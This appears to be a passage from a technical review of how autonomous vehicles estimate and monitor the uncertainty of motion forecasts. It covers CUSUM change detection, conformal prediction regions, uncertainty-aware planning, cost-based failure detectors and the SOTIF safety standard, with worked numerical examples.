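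In the 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues, the high AUROCs for monitoring a vehicle's own plans came largely from distinguishing turns from straight driving. Within turns or within straight driving, the detectors did not reliably separate good plans from bad ones. The 0.918 on SinD could have a similar explanation, since it pools pedestrians with trucks and waiting vehicles with turning ones, and Shao and colleagues do not report results for each group separately.

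In the audit, 79.2% of the plans were more than 1 metre off along the path three seconds ahead, but only 31.5% were more than 1 metre off sideways. A detector judged by total distance is therefore judged mostly on errors of speed and timing. ADE and FDE also combine the two directions, so the SinD and Shifts results don't show which scores detect sideways errors.

Newer test sets could separate these causes better. At SinD, VA and GL, the country, the period and the junction layout all changed together. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset so that the training and test scenes differ in one chosen respect. In one version, the test set is the 15% of scenes with the most road users that human annotators had marked as irrelevant to the vehicle's driving, and those road users are removed. Across five predictors, minADE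 rose by 24% on average, compared with 0.4% for a random split, although removing irrelevant road users should ideally change nothing. Every metric in the benchmark measures forecast error, so developers would still have to run uncertainty scores on these splits to learn which ones rise with the error.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sorts a robot's attempts at a task into four groups, according to whether the situation was familiar and whether the attempt failed. A good failure score should be higher for failures in familiar situations than for successes in unfamiliar ones, and the paper reports that its own scores are. For a motion predictor, the corresponding comparison would be between a wrong forecast at an ordinary T-junction and a correct one on a snowy motorway. A single AUROC for detecting failures or distribution shift does not isolate this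 comparison.

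## From a score to a decision in the vehicle

However well a score ranks forecasts, engineers must still decide which values call for a response from the vehicle and what that response should be. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever a forecast's score passes a fixed limit. But failures are rare, so most of its alarms would be false. A vehicle updates its forecasts several times a second, so a monitor can wait for several bad scores before raising an alarm.

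### Adding up evidence over time

Shortly after each forecast, the vehicle can measure how wrong it was. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, looks for a change for the worse in a stream of such errors. It needs two probability densities, f for errors in normal driving and g for errors after the change. When the error e_t arrives at step t, the running total becomes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(g(e_t) / f(e_t)))

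with S₀ = 0. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. Errors that are more typical of g raise the total, and errors that are more typical of f lower it. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long quiet period does not delay the next alarm.

Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, centred on 3 metres in normal driving and on 4 metres after the change. The logarithm is then e_t − 3.5.

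| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

A threshold of 3 gives an alarm at step 7. A threshold of 0.5 gives one at step 3, after a single bad forecast.

After the change, the total rises by 0.5 per step on average, so doubling the threshold b roughly doubles the delay. The average time between false alarms grows much faster, because it is at least e^b steps. At two steps a second, a threshold of 8.9 guarantees an average of at least an hour between false alarms, but the delay is about 18 steps, or 9 seconds. Larger changes are quicker to detect. If errors jumped to 6 metres and g matched them, the delay would be about 2 steps.

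Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that normal errors fall into a low regime and a high one rather than following one bell curve. They studied two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on city traffic from ApolloScape and nuScenes and motorway traffic from NGSIM. The high regime's share of errors ranged from 5.9% (GRIP++ on NGSIM) to 42.3% (FQA on ApolloScape). On the motorway, errors mostly stayed low and rose during some lane changes and merges, while in the city they often switched between the two regimes. In the paper's example, the number of road users and their speeds hardly changed at these switches.

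The detector assigns each new error to the regime more likely to have produced it, then compares it with normal errors from that regime. It keeps a separate running total and threshold for each regime, and the threshold depends on the spread of that regime's last 50 errors.

Guo and Su created shifts with a known starting time by altering the observed tracks to mislead the predictors, while keeping the movements physically possible. On NGSIM, this raised the ADE of GRIP++ from 7.29 to 9.24 metres. The adaptive detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 for GRIP++ and 0.95 for FQA, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for ordinary CUSUM. It cut the delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps in simulated sequences where each regime tended to persist, but only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps when the regime never changed.

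These results depend on the developer knowing g, the distribution of errors after the shift. When Guo and Su assumed only that errors would grow by a fixed amount, the delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 steps and AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895. The false-alarm rate stayed near 0.035, which by the paper's definition means a false alarm about every 29 steps, or roughly every 15 seconds at two steps a second. That is far too often for a response as disruptive as stopping.

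The method may also miss some shifts. If errors in easy scenes rise to the level normally seen in hard ones, the detector could assign those errors to the high regime and treat them as normal.

Like the detector that forecasts the past, CUSUM relies on errors that have already occurred, so it cannot warn of the first failure. It would suit a case like the towed pickup in Phoenix better than one like the car that stopped in Las Vegas. The errors are also measured late, since the ADE of a 3-second forecast can be computed only after the 3 seconds have passed.

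### Regions with a promised hit rate

A planner could avoid a region around each forecast instead of waiting for errors. The standard deviations that predictors learn can define such a region, but as *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (2024) points out, they come with no guarantee about how often it will contain the true position. Split conformal prediction provides one:

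1. Train the predictor and freeze it.
2. Run it on n calibration scenes that it did not train on.
3. Calculate an error for each scene, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions after 3 seconds.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a target rate of 1 − α, take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
5. In use, draw a circle of radius q around each predicted position.

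Suppose nine calibration scenes have errors of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.4 and 6.0 metres. For a target of 80%, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 2.4 metres. If the new scene comes from the same source as these nine, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the true position is inside the circle. For a target of 95%, the rank is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only nine calibration errors, so no finite circle could guarantee that target.

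The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scenes and the new scene is equally likely. It does not require normal distributions or a good predictor, although a bad predictor gets a large q.

The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new scenes. With only nine scenes, the 2.4-metre circle has a 44% chance of covering less than 80% of future cases. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a stricter guarantee, which requires the calibration set actually drawn to reach the target with high probability. Conformal prediction can meet this guarantee by using a higher-ranked error as the radius. The largest of the nine errors, 6.0 metres, gives a circle that covers at least 80% of future cases with a probability of 87%. More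 calibration data tends to bring the actual rate closer to the target. With 1,000 scenes and a target of 90%, the rate is usually within 2 percentage points of the target.

When a predictor has several modes, a single region around the average forecast would cover the empty space between the branches at a fork in the road. Zhang and Alanwar measure the error from the closest mode and draw a box around every mode. Their boxes have sides two to three times shorter than those from standard conformal prediction.

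### Why the promise fails for particular scenes

Like calibration, this guarantee holds only on average, so a region can meet its target and still fail often in the scenes that matter. If 80% of cars go straight and the region covers 98% of them, it needs to cover only 58% of the turning cars to reach 90% overall. Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every input is generally impossible without assumptions about the data.

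A developer can calibrate separately for each type of scene. Shu, Xu and colleagues did this in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), using a model that predicts 8 seconds ahead and nuPlan, a dataset with over 1,300 hours of driving. They measured errors along and across the road, and required the prediction region to contain the road user at every time step. The table gives the share of paths covered and the average area of the region for two coverage targets.

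| Scene type | Covered, 80% target | Area (m²) | Covered, 90% target | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 | 96.9% | 96 |
| Roundabout | 84.8% | 41 | 92.8% | 118 |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 69 | 88.3% | 233 |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 303 | 91.6% | 691 |

Most results meet the coverage target, but lane changes fall slightly short at 90% and at 95%, where the method covered 93.7%. The group labelled "roundabout" consists of scenes in pick-up and drop-off areas.

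The greater problem is the size of the regions. At an intersection, 691 square metres equals almost 200 metres of a lane 3.5 metres wide. Each mode has its own region, and a path counts as covered if any one of them contains it, so a planner relying on the promised coverage would have to avoid them all. Shu and colleagues therefore also estimate when a forecast stops being usable. With the 80% regions, this happens after 3.9 seconds in normal driving, 1.1 seconds at intersections and 0.8 seconds in lane changes. These times depend on a risk limit they chose, but the last two are far shorter than the 6 seconds a vehicle needs to brake gently from 40 mph.

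A vehicle would also have to recognise the type of scene in time to choose the right region, but labels such as "changing lane" or "starting left turn" may not be clear until the maneuver has begun. Within each type, the guarantee still holds only on average, so dividing scenes into types does not help with trams if the calibration scenes contain none.

### Guarantees when the scenes change

Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability, so guarantees based on scenes from before the shift may no longer hold. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses conformal regions for planning, lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes of such a shift.

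Robust conformal prediction enlarges the region to allow for a shift of limited size. If the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, a region that covers 95% of the old scenes covers at least 90% of the new ones. If the change could be as large as 10 points, the region would have to cover 100% of the old scenes to guarantee 90% of the new ones, which no finite calibration set can ensure. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also assumes a bound on the shift, and its method works only for certain combinations of shift size, failure rate and amount of calibration data.

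The developer has to supply this bound, although nobody knows how large a future shift will be. Even a correct bound guarantees coverage only on average. If trams make up 5% of the new scenes, the region could miss all of them and still cover 90% overall.

*CUQDS* (Huang, He and Miao, 2024) proposes a conformal framework for predictors used in scenes that may differ from their training data. The framework trains the predictor partly to reduce its uncertainty, then corrects its uncertainty estimates when it is in use.

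The software can correct a region during use by changing its radius after each outcome. For a 90% target, it could widen the radius by 9 centimetres after every miss and narrow it by 1 centimetre after every hit. These changes cancel out only when misses make up 10% of outcomes, whatever the scenes are like. This method needs no bound on the shift, but it controls only the long-run miss rate and, like CUSUM, responds only after the forecasts have started to fail.

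A vehicle's own caution can also cause a shift. If it starts leaving larger gaps, other drivers may move into them, and a region calibrated on its earlier driving no longer applies. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this by alternating between driving with the current regions and recalibrating on the resulting behaviour.

### Safety margins, slowing down and asking for help

When data uncertainty is high but the forecast describes it well, the planner can widen its safety margins. If a cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, leaving an extra 0.6 metres reduces the chance of the cyclist coming closer than planned to about 2.5%. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the same rule requires an extra 2 metres. The lane may not have room for that, in which case the vehicle has to wait behind the cyclist.

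Widening the margin helps little if the forecast is wrong, as it is for the truck in scene C. The planner can fall back on the region the other vehicle could physically reach, but that region is large. In the next 2 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second could brake hard and stop after about 6 metres, or accelerate and cover 26 metres. Avoiding that whole stretch of road at every junction would be impractical.

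Slowing down makes such caution practical, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With the same gentle braking, a vehicle needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but only 21 metres from 25 mph. A remote operator can help with a scene that the software fails to interpret, but not in an emergency. If the operator takes 10 seconds to respond, a vehicle at 40 mph travels 179 metres. The vehicle therefore has to slow down or stop first, and stopping in a live traffic lane is hazardous.

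Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving*, compared planners that used different kinds of uncertainty. They split 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a planning benchmark, into training, validation and test sets, with about 400 in the test set. Their predictor outputs four modes, each with its own spread, and the disagreement among an ensemble of five networks gives another measure of uncertainty.

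At each step, the planner generates 241 candidate paths, including emergency braking and acceleration. It estimates the risk of each path by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would cause, then combines the risks across modes and networks by taking either the average or the worst case. Among the paths that pass its collision checks, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost. The last column of the table shows results when the researchers hid some road users and added strong noise to the measured positions.

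| Uncertainty used by the planner | Reached goal | Collided | Reached goal, poor sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 20.6% | 76.6% |
| Spread of a single mode | 83.9% | 15.4% | 79.7% |
| Spread and several modes | 86.7% | 12.5% | 81.2% |
| Spread and disagreement | 88.5% | 10.7% | 86.5% |
| All three | 91.4% | 7.8% | 85.9% |

All of these collision rates would be unacceptable on the road. Average speed was slightly higher with all three than with none, so the planner did not avoid collisions just by driving slowly. Disagreement helped most when sensing was poor, which fits its role as a signal of unfamiliar inputs. The advantage of using all three is less certain, because the last two rows differ by only about a dozen scenarios in normal tests and their order reverses when sensing is poor.

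In tests by Shao and colleagues, disagreement among five networks' forecasts helped the planner only when it treated each forecast as a separate possible future. When they averaged the forecasts and added the disagreement to their spread, the vehicle reached its goal in 84.6% of scenarios, compared with 84.9% when they left the disagreement out. Success rose to 88.5% when the planner assessed the risk from each forecast separately, took the worst case, and also checked its paths for collisions with each forecast. The worst-case rule resembles the pessimistic version of Robust Imitative Planning.

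The study did not test slowing down, stopping or calling an operator in response to high disagreement. Its planner still needed at least one network's forecast to be close to the truth, which would not happen in scene C.

### Alarms only for errors that change the plan

Many wrong forecasts are harmless. If a car in the next lane is forecast to go straight but turns away from the vehicle, the vehicle's path is still safe. If the car turns into the vehicle's lane instead, the planner has to react. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a detector that raises an alarm only for errors that make the vehicle's path unsafe.

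The detector uses the planner's cost, which rises when the vehicle gets close to other road users or would soon hit them. For each road user, the detector samples possible trajectories from the predictor and calculates the cost of each one at every future step. As each step arrives, it calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if this is higher than all, or nearly all, of the predicted costs for that step.

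The number of samples can be chosen without any test data. Suppose a failure means that the actual cost is in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, and the alarm sounds only when the actual cost exceeds every sample. A false alarm can then occur only if no sample falls in the top 5%. With 59 samples, this happens with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The limits on false alarms and missed failures always add up to 100%, so the same calculation limits missed failures only to 95%, which is almost no guarantee.

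Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 2,568 forecasts from nuPlan. People had inspected plots of the predicted and actual trajectories and marked 3.5% of the forecasts as harmfully wrong. The table gives each detector's results at its best threshold.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost against predicted cost | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
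| Collision possible if the other driver is hostile | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Low likelihood of the actual movement | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last row uses the likelihood that the predictor assigned to what happened. This measures very well how surprising the movement was, but it is a poor guide to danger. On recordings of human driving without collisions, it flagged 58.5% of forecasts, while the cost-based detector flagged about 6%. Two existing statistical tests, also applied to the planning cost, had AUROCs of 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the improvement probably comes from monitoring the cost rather than from this particular test.

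Even so, at these rates only about 28% of the cost-based detector's alarms would be real. The best threshold was also chosen on the test data, which makes every detector in the table look better than it would on new data. When Farid and colleagues set the detector in advance to miss fewer than 5% of failures, it missed 13.9%, because the people labelling the data counted much smaller increases in cost as harmful.

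Like CUSUM, this detector uses what has already happened. Engineers could apply the same idea in advance by checking whether another plausible motion of a nearby road user would change the vehicle's plan. The vehicle would then not need to respond to a high uncertainty score for a car driving away on the far side of the junction, but it might brake for a car edging out of a driveway ahead even if that car's score was only moderate.

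### Uncertainty in safety engineering

No component had broken in the Phoenix collisions. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, in which a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. Engineers call this field SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a short circuit.

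ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A vehicle towed backwards at an angle was probably an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo until December 2023.

Uncertainty scores could help with that search. *Uncertainty as a criterion for SOTIF evaluation of deep learning models* proposes adding model uncertainty to the criteria for evaluating trajectory predictors under the standard. It estimates this uncertainty by running a single network once, because a vehicle has limited computing power and time. In tests on CARLA simulator data, high uncertainty revealed weaknesses in unknown and potentially hazardous scenarios. Developers could then use those scenarios for further training.

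Searching recorded drives is easier than warning a moving vehicle, because a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time but doesn't make a vehicle brake. However, engineers know what happened next in a recorded drive, so they can look for large errors directly. A score is more useful there for finding scenes where the forecast was right by luck, such as one where a tram happened to turn the way an untrained network guessed. Low uncertainty is not evidence that a scenario is safe, since the network in scene C was 99% certain and wrong.
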